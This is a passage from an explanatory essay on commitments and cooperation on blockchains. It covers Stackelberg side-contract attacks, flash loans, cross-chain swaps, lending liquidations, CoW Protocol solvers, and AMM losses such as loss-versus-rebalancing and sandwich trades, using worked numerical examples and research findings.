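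The order of commitments matters much less in Tennenholtz's theory, where the players submit their programs simultaneously and the folk theorem doesn't determine which of many outcomes they reach. On a blockchain, one contract comes before another, and the model predicts that this order will decide much of the bargaining. Whoever controls the order also gains power. 20squares' *Credible Commitments via Open Games* (2022) set out to model a Prisoner's Dilemma with a coordinator who sets the order of the players' commitments, and predicted that the players would bribe the coordinator to put their own commitments first.

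### A fee auction with three bidders

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) uses the term *side contracts* for contracts that players deploy to influence a game whose designer did not intend them to be used. The later papers call it a *Stackelberg attack* when side contracts let a player change the outcome. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach apply the idea to the fees that users offer to get their transactions into a block.

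In the simplest example, three bidders want two places, and each knows what a place is worth to the others. Bidder 1 values a place least and bidder 3 values it most. Normally, bidders 2 and 3 each bid just above bidder 1's value and get the places. Suppose bidder 3 can deploy a contract first. The contract commits bidder 3 to a tiny bid if the other two commit to slightly smaller ones, and to the normal bid otherwise. If the other two comply, bidder 3 gets a place for almost nothing, and they draw lots for the second place, which also costs almost nothing.

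Bidder 1 would normally get nothing, so any chance in a lottery is an improvement. The outcome depends on bidder 2, who must choose between a certain place at the normal price and half a chance of a free one. Leaving out the tiny bids, bidder 2 complies if

v₂ / 2 > v₂ − v₁,

where v₁ and v₂ are the values that bidders 1 and 2 put on a place. The left side is the expected gain from the lottery and the right side is the normal surplus. The table gives two cases in which a place is worth $10 to bidder 2.

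| Value to bidder 1 | Bidder 2's normal surplus | Bidder 2's expected gain from the lottery | Bidder 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2 | $5 | Complies |
| $2 | $8 | $5 | Refuses |

In the $8 case all three bidders gain, and the block's producer loses nearly $16 in fees. The contract therefore works more like a cartel of buyers than like extortion. It resembles the price-matching pledges described earlier, except that here the seller loses money from the cooperation. Carrying out the threat costs bidder 3 nothing, because it only means returning to normal bidding.

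The example also shows that the attack needs bidders whose values are fairly close together and who know those values well enough to predict one another's choices. A bidder who dislikes risk may refuse the lottery even when the formula favours it. On today's Ethereum, the bidders could save only the tip, since the network would still collect and destroy the base fee.

### Two escrow contracts and a hard question

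Designers want to know in advance whether a contract is open to such threats. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. They prove that only one resists Stackelberg attacks.

The vulnerable contract handles digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the item beforehand, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint, and the buyer loses their deposit if the two match. If the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20, an honest trade earns the buyer $40. But the seller can first commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery. The buyer still earns $20 by complying and nothing by refusing, so the buyer complies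 and forfeits the deposit.

The seller receives the same amount either way. This counts as an attack under the proof's assumption that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer to harm others. The result is therefore more a warning about spiteful sellers, or sellers with some outside motive, than about greedy ones. The resistant contract sends disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who provoked a false dispute might lose it, and so has a reason not to make the threat.

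The two contracts serve the same purpose, and a designer could easily miss the difference. Checking for it systematically is hard. At each decision with two options, a player can remove either option or keep both, so 20 separate decisions allow up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to cut the tree. A contract that reacts to other contracts must specify a response to every cut they could make.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games with two contracts in which everyone can see all earlier moves. Landis and Schwartzbach use it to test two-player games of that kind for resistance, but prove that testing for resistance is *PSPACE-hard* in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. No one knows a fast method for PSPACE-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.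 A designer can still prove that a particular contract is safe, as in the escrow example, but cannot rely on a general tool to do it.

### Why the threats have stayed theoretical

Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone can carry out these attacks today, and they give several reasons in a less technical essay, *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*. If the attacks were possible, they would be so lucrative that they would probably have ruined some blockchains already. On Ethereum, a user has to state the fee when sending a transaction and cannot make it depend on what another contract contains. It is also very hard for a contract to detect whether somebody has deployed another contract, let alone determine exactly what that contract does. Finally, a threat has no effect on people who have never heard of it.

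These reasons are not equally strong. The lack of ruined blockchains could also be because few people had thought of the attack. The fingerprint instruction makes a contract fairly easy to inspect once its address is known, but finding the contract is still a problem. The rule about fees is the most solid obstacle to the auction attack, but developers could change it. Landis and Schwartzbach worry about this because new systems keep adding ways to make conditional commitments.

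The auction attack has another weakness, which Landis and Schwartzbach acknowledge in the description of a later research grant. The bidders need to put their contracts on a blockchain, and the block producer who would lose money can refuse to include them. They suggest that the producer therefore really moves first, unless the bidders deploy their contracts on a different blockchain. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach 2024) accordingly gives the first move to a block producer. The producer of the next block uses a commitment to stop later producers from competing on price, and can then charge users as much as a monopolist would. Landis and Schwartzbach consider this attack infeasible today as well, partly because blockchains offer contracts too few instructions.

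Nobody appears to have documented a Stackelberg attack on a live blockchain. The contract containing the threat would be public, so a large, successful attack would be hard to hide completely. But if the targets obey the threat, it is never carried out and might leave little trace apart from the contract's code.

### Commitments that respond to actions

The same power to commit can help everyone in a group. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) avoid the difficulty of reading code by letting players respond to one another's actions. Each player submits a *reaction function*, a rule that gives the player's action for every combination of the others' actions. There are infinitely many possible programs, but only four such rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite.

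An outcome is possible only if it is consistent with every player's rule. If both players submit the copying rule, they can both cooperate or both defect. The theory assumes that they get the outcome they both prefer, which is mutual cooperation and pays $3 each at the payoffs used earlier. If one player switches to always defecting, mutual defection becomes the only consistent outcome, and that player earns $1. Cooperation is therefore stable, and an extra space or comment in a player's code doesn't change this.

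The method is most useful in larger groups. Suppose n people can each contribute to a project that benefits all of them. If person i contributes aᵢ, that person's payoff is

uᵢ = λ × (total contributions) − aᵢ, with 1/n < λ < 1.

Each dollar contributed returns less than a dollar to the person who paid it but more than a dollar to the group, so everyone would rather let others pay. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each person commit to matching the others' average contribution, rounded down.

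If four people can each give up to $10 and λ = 0.4, each gains $6 when all give $10. If one gives nothing while the other three follow the matching rule, each of the three starts at $10, finds that the others' contributions average $6.67, and drops to $6, then to $4, $2, $1 and $0. The free-rider gains nothing instead of $6. If the other three had promised $10 unconditionally, the free-rider would have gained $12.

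The direction of rounding matters because, if everyone rounded up, each person would be tempted to give slightly less than the others. One person could give $9 while the others still gave $10, and would gain $6.60 instead of $6.

If a project is only as good as its weakest part, each person should instead match the *smallest* contribution among the others. In laboratory experiments, people in this situation usually fall short of the best outcome because each fears that someone else will hold back. A binding promise to match removes the risk of contributing more than the least generous participant.

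These results depend on favourable assumptions. Some sets of rules allow no consistent outcome, like the two shops that promised to undercut each other. Gudmundsson and Hougaard rank that case below every other, and avoid it in their group projects by considering only rules under which people never give less when others give more. Without further restrictions, any outcome can be stable once there are four players, including very bad ones, so their theory allows too many outcomes, as the folk theorem does. The matching rule is also not always the best reply, because free-riding is still better against people who contribute unconditionally.

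The design requires much less of Ethereum than program equilibrium does, because no contract would need to judge another's code. Each participant would deploy a contract containing their rule and a deposit that caps their contribution. A shared coordinating contract would then collect the rules, find a consistent outcome, make the payments and return any leftover money. Participants would only need to read the coordinating contract once, before depositing anything. Gudmundsson and Hougaard outline this system but don't build it, and nobody appears to have documented a group using reaction functions of this kind with real money on a blockchain.

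## Trade and lending between strangers through all-or-nothing transactions

Reaction functions remain theoretical, but strangers have traded and lent to one another on blockchains in very large amounts since 2020. Cooperation was most reliable when the network enforced the whole exchange as a single step, or when a deposit covered what one side could gain by cheating. Neither arrangement requires anyone to judge the other party's character, or even to read their code.

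### How one transaction replaces trust

Suppose Ann wants to trade tokens with Bob, whom she has never met. If she sends hers first, he can keep them and send nothing. On a single blockchain, they can avoid this by using a contract that makes both transfers in one transaction. Each gives the contract permission to move the agreed tokens, and Ann then calls it. The contract sends Ann's tokens to Bob, and then Bob's tokens to Ann. If the second transfer fails, perhaps because Bob has already spent his tokens, the network cancels the first, and Ann loses only the gas. Such an all-or-nothing transaction is called *atomic*, a term that comes from databases (Mandin, 2025, *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*).

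An atomic transaction makes cheating impossible rather than punishing it. If the players in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma put their gifts into one atomic transaction, either both gifts go through and each player earns $3, or neither does and each can still take $1. Neither player can get the $4 for defecting against a cooperator, so neither has to predict what the other will do. The contract only has to check that both transfers happened.

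### Flash loans

This method also works for lending, through a *flash loan*, in which the borrower puts up no collateral and takes and repays the money within the same transaction. Borrowers normally need time, which also gives them a chance to disappear, but a flash loan removes that chance by requiring repayment before the transaction ends.

Suppose a token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another. A bot's contract borrows $100,000 from a lending contract, buys 1,000 tokens on the first exchange, sells them on the second for $101,000, and repays the loan with a $50 fee. The bot's owner keeps $950, less gas. If the price on the second exchange drops first and the sale brings in only $99,000, the bot's contract can't repay the loan. The transaction then fails, and the network cancels the sale, the purchase and the loan, so the lender still has the $100,000.

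The developers of Marble, a small Ethereum project, proposed flash loans in 2018. The lending system Aave made the first one Mandin could find, for $33.10, in January 2020. By January 2025, borrowers had taken out nearly 24 million flash loans on eleven blockchains, worth more than $3 trillion. About 10 million of those loans, worth over $2 trillion, were made in 2024. The dollar totals exaggerate the capital involved, since $1 million lent in a hundred successive transactions counts as $100 million. More recent figures are incomplete. Cryptonews' *Aave Leads DeFi for 3 Months with $7.5B Flash Loan Volume* covers only Aave, for part of 2025.

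No borrower has defaulted on a flash loan, because a loan that the borrower fails to repay never takes effect. The lack of defaults therefore reflects this mechanism rather than the borrowers' honesty, and even thieves who use flash loans to fund attacks repay them. The lender's remaining risk is a fault in the lending contract.

Flash loans are cheap because they cost the lender almost nothing. Mandin calculates an average fee of about 0.003 per cent, and 18 of the 93 lenders charged no fee at all. More than three quarters of the loans paid for arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences as in the example. For a bot's owner, the alternative is to keep money idle until an opportunity appears. Let R be what that money could earn elsewhere in a day, ρ the probability of an opportunity that day, and f the cost of the flash loan, including extra gas, as a share of the amount borrowed.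 In Mandin's model, borrowing is the cheaper choice if

ρ × f < R.

If money could earn 0.01 per cent a day elsewhere and an opportunity comes one day in ten, keeping money ready forgoes about 0.1 per cent per opportunity, so a flash loan is worth using if its fee is lower than that. Flash loans let a trader with very little money compete with rich traders for the same opportunities, provided the whole plan fits into one transaction.

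### Swaps between two blockchains

An atomic transaction can't cover two blockchains, because neither network can cancel a transfer on the other. The usual substitute is a pair of contracts with hash and time locks. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes the exchange as four transactions. If Ann has tokens on one chain and wants Bob's coin on another, they proceed as follows:

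1. Ann picks a secret number and computes its fingerprint, or *hash*. She locks her tokens in a contract that will pay Bob if he supplies the secret, and will let her take them back after, say, 48 hours.
2. Bob copies the fingerprint and locks his coin in a contract on the other chain. It will pay Ann if she supplies the secret, and will let him take the coin back after 24 hours.
3. Ann claims the coin, which makes her secret public.
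4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to claim the tokens.

Bob's contract has the shorter deadline so that he still has a day to claim the tokens if Ann waits until the last moment. If either of them stops before the third step, both recover what they locked. Neither can take what the other locked without giving up their own, as long as Bob is watching and both networks process transactions on time.

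But Ann can wait to see how prices move before she completes the swap. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) compares her position to owning a call option (the right to buy at a fixed price until some date) that she didn't pay for. Suppose the tokens and the coin are each worth $100, and by the time Ann has to decide, the coin is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90. She completes the swap at $110, gaining $10 at Bob's expense, and walks away at $90. On average she gains $5 and Bob loses $5, although the terms looked fair. Bob has a similar choice before he locks his coin, but after that he can only wait.

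*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020) models both traders as free to continue or stop at every stage, and works backwards from the last one. In this model, the chance that a swap succeeds depends on the agreed rate, the current price and how much that price fluctuates. One remedy is a deposit that Ann forfeits to Bob if she abandons the swap. With a $10 deposit, she would no longer gain by doing so when the coin falls to $90. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (2021) develops this kind of protection. Mazumdar's design, Quick Swap, also lets a party who no longer wants the deal cancel it, so that the other side's assets aren't locked until the deadline.

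### A standing reward for closing bad loans

Most borrowers want money for longer than one transaction, so lending contracts require them to deposit something worth more than the loan. If the deposit loses value, the contract offers a reward to any stranger who deals with the problem, a job that a bank would give to an employee.

Chiu and Danisman (2026), in *DeFi Lending*, explain how this works on version 3 of Aave. The contract computes a *health factor* for each borrower:

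health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / value of debt.

Suppose a borrower deposits ether worth $10,000, with a threshold of 80 per cent, and borrows $7,000. The health factor is 8,000 / 7,000, or 1.14. If ether falls by 15 per cent, the health factor drops to 6,800 / 7,000, or 0.97. Once it is below 1, anyone may repay up to half the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. This is called *liquidation*. With a 5 per cent bonus, a bot repays $3,500 and receives ether worth $3,675, and the borrower's health factor recovers to 1.10. If the health factor falls below 0.95, the bot may repay the whole debt. The bot can fund the repayment with a flash loan, then sell the ether and repay the flash loan in the same transaction.

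In ordinary times this has protected lenders well. Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) found in *Liquidations* that by September 2020 bots immediately closed over 70 per cent of eligible positions on Compound, another lending system. Chiu and Danisman report that Aave's version 3 on Ethereum had about $6 billion in loans in 2024 and no bad debt, while 0.59 per cent of loans at five large American banks and 0.65 per cent at five Canadian ones were non-performing. The comparison favours Aave, because banks lend to people who can't put up more than they borrow. Banks also eventually recover part of their non-performing loans, whereas Aave's figure counts only the debt left after the collateral is used up.

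Borrowers pay for the lenders' safety. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) concluded in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* that the designs of the time rewarded liquidators well but sold too much of the borrowers' collateral at a discount. Chiu and Danisman put the fees in the ten largest waves of liquidations on Aave at 5 to 10 per cent of the amount liquidated. The total loss rises to between 10 and 30 per cent if it includes the gains borrowers would have made by selling at the best moment of the price recovery.

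A few specialists collect most of the rewards, although anyone may claim them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 38,225 liquidations on Ethereum between September 2024 and October 2026, and the 50 busiest of 762 addresses carried out 77 per cent of them. The number of active addresses grew, however, from 98 in the last quarter of 2024 to 134 in the third quarter of 2026. In a separate record of Aave liquidations, *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) attributes 46 per cent to five liquidators.

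The race for the reward is also wasteful. In *Signals and Spoils*, Sevim and Torres (2026) studied 10 October 2025, the largest day of liquidations on record, when bots carried out 2,986 liquidations on Aave across four chains. On the three chains without a public mempool, 57 per cent of liquidators speculated by sending repeated transactions in the hope that one would land just after a price update made a loan eligible for liquidation. Many of these transactions only filled blocks and raised everyone's fees.

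### When nobody bid against zero

A standing reward works only if someone can collect it, as MakerDAO learned in March 2020. Its borrowers lock up ether and receive Dai, a dollar stablecoin. At the time, MakerDAO auctioned the collateral behind bad loans to bots that bid in Dai, and relied on competition between them for a fair price.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value. Ethereum became so congested that gas prices soared and many transactions were late or failed. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), about 1,200 borrowers fell below the collateral limit, which set off 4,447 auctions. Only about four operators were running bots to bid in them. One had technical trouble with its bot and another ran out of Dai. The other two began to bid almost nothing, and for several hours they often won.

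CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* cites a count by the research team whiterabbit, in which 1,462 of 3,994 MakerDAO liquidations gave the collateral away practically free, at a cost of $8.3 million. A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes, a period MakerDAO had earlier shortened from three days.

The contracts ran exactly as written, but the assumption that a second bidder would always turn up was wrong. The length of the auctions made this worse. A bidder had to commit Dai in one transaction and collect the ether in a later one, so a flash loan could not fund the bid. MakerDAO reports that bidders used up their Dai much faster than they could turn ether back into it. The auctions also did not limit how much extra collateral a bidder could take, and one borrower lost 35,000 ether. On Aave, a fixed bonus sets that limit, as long as the contract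 has the right price.

The auctions left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short. Under its rules, the holders of its voting token, MKR, had to cover this, so the system created and sold 20,980 new MKR, which diluted their holdings. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that MakerDAO decided in September not to compensate borrowers whose collateral was liquidated.

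MKR holders voted to adjust the auctions to what Ethereum could handle under strain, and to accept USDC, a stablecoin backed by dollars, as collateral that wouldn't fall with ether. They also gained the power to suspend auctions and liquidations at once, according to Crowdfund Insider. In *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, Kjaeer (2021) judged that the system worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress, when lenders need it most.

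Collateral can also be worthless from the start. Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the KelpDAO thief deposited about $200 million of the stolen tokens on Aave and borrowed another currency against them. Aave's contracts still valued the tokens as if they were sound, so they offered no reward for liquidating the loans. NYDIG estimated the bad debt at between $123 million and $230 million, more than Aave's insurance could cover. According to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*, Aave's token holders had to vote for a temporary false price to close the thief's loans. A lender who takes a deposit doesn't have to trust the borrower, but does have to trust the source the contract uses to value the deposit.

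### Solvers under rules and deposits

A contract can enforce repayment more easily than a good price, because it can't easily tell whether a better price was available. CoW Protocol, an exchange that uses *batch auctions*, enforces some terms of a trade by code and others by deposit. A user signs an order that states the worst price they will accept, and the order stays out of the mempool, where bots could prepare a sandwich trade against it. Competing firms called *solvers* propose ways to fill a batch of orders, and the winner carries out its proposal. The contract rejects any settlement that breaks a user's limit, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) treats this guarantee as the core of the design.

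Suppose a user offers one ether for at least $2,970 when the best available price is $3,000. A solver could pay her $2,975 without violating her limit. Competition should prevent this, and where it doesn't, CoW requires solvers to at least match the prices on Ethereum's main public exchanges. Other rules, listed in MEV Blocker's *Competition rules*, forbid solvers from shifting gains between users' orders or misusing the tokens in the settlement contract. The forum post *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* explains that people enforce such rules afterwards, and that every solver is backed by a deposit to pay for violations.

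CoW DAO's *EBBO rules* require a solver that breaks the price rule to refund the user. If it fails to, CoW suspends it and, after three days of public discussion, holds a vote. If the vote passes, CoW takes the refund from the deposit, and otherwise it reinstates the solver. The voters only have to judge one trade, not whether the solver is honest in general. Because the amount taken equals the refund, a solver that cheats and is caught mostly just gives the money back. The stronger deterrent is probably the loss of future business, which a small group can impose. Blockworks reports that any four of fifteen keyholders can admit or remove a solver.

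CoW has used the deposits to recover losses. In February 2023, a hacker took $166,183 in accumulated fees from the settlement contract through a solver called Barter, which CoW had admitted eleven days earlier. Voters approved a proposal, *Slashing of the Barter Solver* (Anna, 2023), to recover the loss from the deposit that covered Barter. They did the same after a November 2024 incident with the solver GlueX cost the contract $76,783. *Slashing of the GlueX Protocol solver and the CoW DAO bonding pool* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) states that no users' money was at risk and that GlueX had already repaid the pool that vouched for it.

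Solvers behaved worse when nothing bound them to the prices they quoted. They also compete to quote a price before a user places an order, and harisang, felixhenneke and hchone (2025) complained in *Aligning quoting and solving behavior of solvers* that many quoted optimistic prices and then didn't match them when filling the order. Since August 2025, a solver has earned a reward for a quote only if it later fills the order at least as well as it promised.

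Whether users get better prices depends on the token and on which version of Uniswap is used for comparison. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, examined trades from August 2023 to February 2024 on CoW and two similar exchanges, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion. They simulated what each user would have received from a single pool on Uniswap, a widely used exchange that sets prices by formula. For trades between ether and USDC, all three generally gave better prices than Uniswap's second version, but only CoW consistently beat the third, by more than 0.2 per cent on the largest trades. For PEPE, a less traded token, all three clearly beat the third version, which held little PEPE, and barely beat the second.

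These results may overstate the benefit of competition. A user could have split a trade across several pools, and the data exclude orders that no solver filled. CoW was also giving solvers 16 million of its own tokens a year, so its token holders may have paid for some of the users' gains. CoW DAO's *Solver rewards* describes the competition as still subsidized.

In December 2025, CoW replaced a fixed limit on solvers' rewards with one that rises with the revenue from each settlement. Zhang (2026) found in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* that the largest solver's share of trading value then rose from 29.6 to 39.5 per cent. One firm accounted for most of the overall increase in concentration, but even without it, large orders became more concentrated among a few solvers and small orders less so. The number of active solvers stayed at about 22. Zhang detected no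 change in the prices users received. The study could reliably detect an average change of about 0.07 per cent, or $70 on a $100,000 order.

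## Automated market makers, which trade with anyone by a public formula

An automated market maker (AMM) is a contract that holds two tokens and exchanges one for the other with anyone, at a price set by a public formula. It doesn't need solvers, the firms that some other exchanges have to select, monitor and sometimes take deposits from. It can't refuse a customer, wait for a better offer or close overnight. Version 2 of Uniswap is under a thousand lines of public code, and nobody can change it, including its developers, as Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022) note in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*.

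In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate was a mistake, because the other player could then defect at no risk. An AMM makes a commitment of this kind, and bots take money from it every day. But its owners collect a fee on each trade, so they still profit if the fees exceed the losses.

### How the formula sets a price

The tokens in an AMM's pool come from *liquidity providers*, who own it in proportion to what they put in and can withdraw their share at any time. If the pool holds an amount x of one token and y of the other, Uniswap's version 2 accepts any trade that keeps their product the same:

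x · y = k.

Anyone who takes out some of one token must therefore put in enough of the other. For a very small trade, the price of the first token is y / x.

Suppose a pool charges no fees and holds 100 ETH (ether) and 200,000 USDC, so that k is 20 million and the price of ether is 2,000 USDC. Ether then rises to 2,100 on outside exchanges such as Binance. The formula doesn't use outside prices, so the pool still sells ether from 2,000 upwards. An arbitrage bot buys from it until the pool's price reaches 2,100. By then the pool holds 97.59 ETH and 204,939 USDC. The bot has paid about 4,939 USDC for about 2.41 ETH, which it can sell elsewhere for 5,061. It gains about 122 USDC, and the pool's owners are 122 USDC worse off than if they had sold the same ether at the new price.

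If ether then falls back to 2,000, another bot buys 2.41 ETH outside for 4,820 USDC and sells it to the pool for 4,939. The pool again holds exactly 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC. Its owners have lost nothing compared with people who kept their tokens, which is why traders call the earlier shortfall *impermanent loss*. But the two bots have made 241 USDC between them, as much as someone would have made by selling 2.41 ETH at 2,100 and buying it back at 2,000. The pool earned nothing because it sold and bought back the 2.41 ETH for the same 4,939 USDC.

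### Loss-versus-rebalancing

Milionis and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure, *loss-versus-rebalancing* (LVR). They imagine a portfolio that always holds as much ether as the pool but makes every trade at the outside price. LVR is how far the pool falls behind this portfolio. A rise or fall in ether's price changes the value of both ether holdings equally, so LVR leaves out the risk of owning ether and measures only the loss from trading at outdated prices.

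When the outside price rises from P by a small amount dP, the pool sells a small amount of ether, dx, at an average price about halfway between the old and new prices. It therefore loses dx · dP / 2. A larger price move increases both dx and dP, so the loss grows with the square of the move. Over time, any AMM with a smooth formula loses value at the rate

ℓ = ½ σ² P² |x′(P)|,

where σ is the volatility of the price and x′(P) is the rate at which the pool's ether changes as the price changes. In a constant-product pool, x = √(k/P) and the whole pool is worth V = 2√(kP), so the formula reduces to

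ℓ / V = σ² / 8.

If the price typically moves by 5 per cent a day, the pool loses 0.05² / 8, or about 0.031 per cent, of its value each day, which is about 11 per cent a year. A pool worth 400,000 USDC loses 125 USDC a day, close to the 122 in the example. The loss grows with the square of the volatility, so if the price typically moved by 10 per cent a day, the pool would lose four times as much.

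*Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) describes LVR as the value of the options that a pool's owners give up by committing in advance to a schedule of prices. The owners give everybody the same kind of free option that Ann held over Bob in the swap between two blockchains.

The formula depends on the simplifying assumptions that arbitrage bots pay no fees or gas, can trade at every instant instead of once per block, and make trades too small to move the outside price. It also depends on that price changing only in small steps and on the owners neither adding nor withdrawing tokens.

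Fees make the biggest difference in practice. If a pool charges 0.3 per cent, a bot has no reason to trade until the gap between the two prices is wider than that. *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* finds that the bots' profit is then roughly the LVR multiplied by the fraction of time the gap is wide enough. *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity* (Schlegel, 2025) adapts the theory to outside markets where trading is costly. This version suits obscure tokens better than ether.

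Assuming that prices move in small steps leads to the opposite error, underestimating arbitrage. Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, point to one second in December 2024 when the price of ether on Binance jumped from 3,542 to 3,640. Arbitrage pays best during such jumps. For one large version 2 pool in September 2025, models with smooth prices predicted arbitrage profits of $48 a day, while a model that allowed jumps predicted $1,454. Strict tests could identify only about half as much arbitrage trading on the blockchain as the jump model predicted, but that was still about five times what the smooth models predicted, so the smooth models were clearly too low.

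### Whether fees cover the loss

In early measurements, owners earned more in fees than they lost to LVR. Milionis and colleagues studied Uniswap's version 2 pool for ether and USDC from August 2021 to July 2022, and put the difference at 8.16 per cent of the pool's value a year. The owners still lost 6.2 per cent overall, because ether fell. Bichuch and Feinstein (2025), in *The Price of Liquidity*, found a much narrower margin in the main version 3 pool for the same tokens. In 2023 and 2024, an owner whose money was available at every price would have lost about $97 to LVR for each $100 of fees.

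Most owners in version 3 choose a price range and earn fees only while the price is inside it. Because their money doesn't have to cover distant prices, each dollar supports much more trading. When ether is at 2,000, an owner who covers only prices from 1,900 to 2,100 earns about 40 times as much in fees per dollar as one who covers every price. LVR per dollar is also about 40 times as large, so narrowing the range magnifies the owner's net gain or loss.

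For *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026), Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at Uniswap's developer, measured the results from February to November 2025. They compared each trade's price with Binance's price 15 seconds later, and credited the owners with the fees but left out gas. The table gives their results for pools of ether and USDC on Ethereum.

| Uniswap version | Trading fee | Owners' result per $10,000 traded | Owners' total result |
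|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30% | +$9.32 | +$0.9 million |
| 3 | 0.05% | −$1.15 | −$5.4 million |
| 3 | 0.30% | −$0.71 | −$0.4 million |
| 4 | 0.05% | −$3.03 | −$3.1 million |
| 4 | 0.30% | −$0.88 | −$0.1 million |

The losses in the two pools with a 0.30 per cent fee are small enough to be chance, but those in the 0.05 per cent pools are too large for that. The oldest and simplest design did best, though this may have more to do with who trades there than with the formula. Traders who shop around for the best price tend to avoid a pool that charges six times as much, and the customers who remain may be more profitable.

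The averages also combine owners who fare differently. Some add money just before a large trade and withdraw it right after, so they collect fees but are rarely exposed to an outdated price. When Sadeghi and colleagues excluded money that stayed in the version 3 pool for 20 seconds or less, the average loss for the other owners was $1.51 per $10,000, compared with $1.15 for all owners. The contract has to follow its formula, but its owners are free to withdraw, and those who commit for the shortest time leave a larger share of the losses to the others.

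### Slippage limits and the sandwich trade

Traders make a public commitment too. Suppose a trader wants to spend 10,000 USDC in the original pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC. The formula gives her about 4.76 ETH at an average price of 2,100 USDC, which is above the starting price of 2,000 because her own purchase drives the price up. She could receive less if other trades reach the pool after she signs but before her trade executes, so she adds a *slippage limit*, which sets the smallest amount she will accept. With a limit of 1 per cent, the contract cancels her purchase if it would bring her less than about 4.71 ETH.

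The contract always enforces the limit, which protects her from a very bad price. But while her transaction waits in the mempool, anyone can read the worst price she will accept, so she can expect to pay it. She can't avoid this by setting the limit to zero, because almost any purchase ahead of hers would then cancel her own, and she would still owe gas.

A bot can exploit the limit with a *sandwich trade*. It buys ether just before she does, which raises the price she pays, and sells just after, when her purchase has raised the price further. The pool applies the same formula to all three trades. She may get only 4.71 ETH. The missing 0.05 ETH, worth about $95, is the most she can lose this way, and the bot's profit comes out of it.

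*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,786,785 sandwich trades against purchases and sales in Ethereum's public mempool between July 2023 and June 2026. The average was about 1,600 a day, although the daily number fell sharply over the period. Nearly 99 per cent made money before gas, with a typical profit of around $10. Only 195 bots made these trades, and one of them made 55 per cent. The busiest ten made 84 per cent.

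The total depends on what counts as a sandwich bot. Many bots trade in both directions all day and sometimes surround another trade by accident, so Heimbach and colleagues included only bots for which sandwiches made up at least a quarter of their trading. The largest bot only just qualified, at 29 per cent. Raising the threshold to a third would reduce the total to about 760,000, and lowering it to a tenth would increase it to 2.7 million. At every threshold, fewer than 240 bots accounted for the whole total.

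Estimates of what victims lost are less reliable than the counts. A public dashboard reported that a user lost $1.79 million on one trade, but *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the forum of the research group Flashbots, calls that figure "economically detached from reality". Rarely traded tokens often have no meaningful market price from which to calculate a loss.

A trade's small size offers little protection against sandwiching. In May 2026 the bot known as jaredfromsubway.eth put up more than $1.14 million to sandwich a swap worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders. A month later the same bot lost about $7.5 million to a trap, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

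### Attempts to reduce the losses

Private routes have changed traders' behaviour the most. A wallet can send a transaction straight to the builders who assemble blocks instead of announcing it in the mempool. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the public mempool's share of trades on Ethereum's main AMMs fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to below 20 per cent in mid-2026. They found 30,607 sandwiches on the private routes over the three years, fewer than one for every fifty sandwiches in the mempool. Seven bots carried them out, and similarities in the bots' code and funding indicate a single operator.

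The amount lost on private routes is uncertain. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) examined only November and December 2024 and found 2,932 private sandwiches, which cost victims about $409,000 and earned the attackers about $294,000. The average profit was $100, whereas Heimbach and colleagues' figures give about $20 before fees. Traders can also be sandwiched without a public mempool. Solana, a faster blockchain, has never had a public mempool like Ethereum's, yet Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches there, which earned bots $345 million after fees. They found none on Arbitrum, which keeps waiting transactions private in a different way.

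CoW's batch auctions also keep orders out of the mempool. But hiding traders' orders doesn't protect a pool's owners, who lose money because the pool's price is public and out of date. Reducing their losses requires changing the AMM itself.

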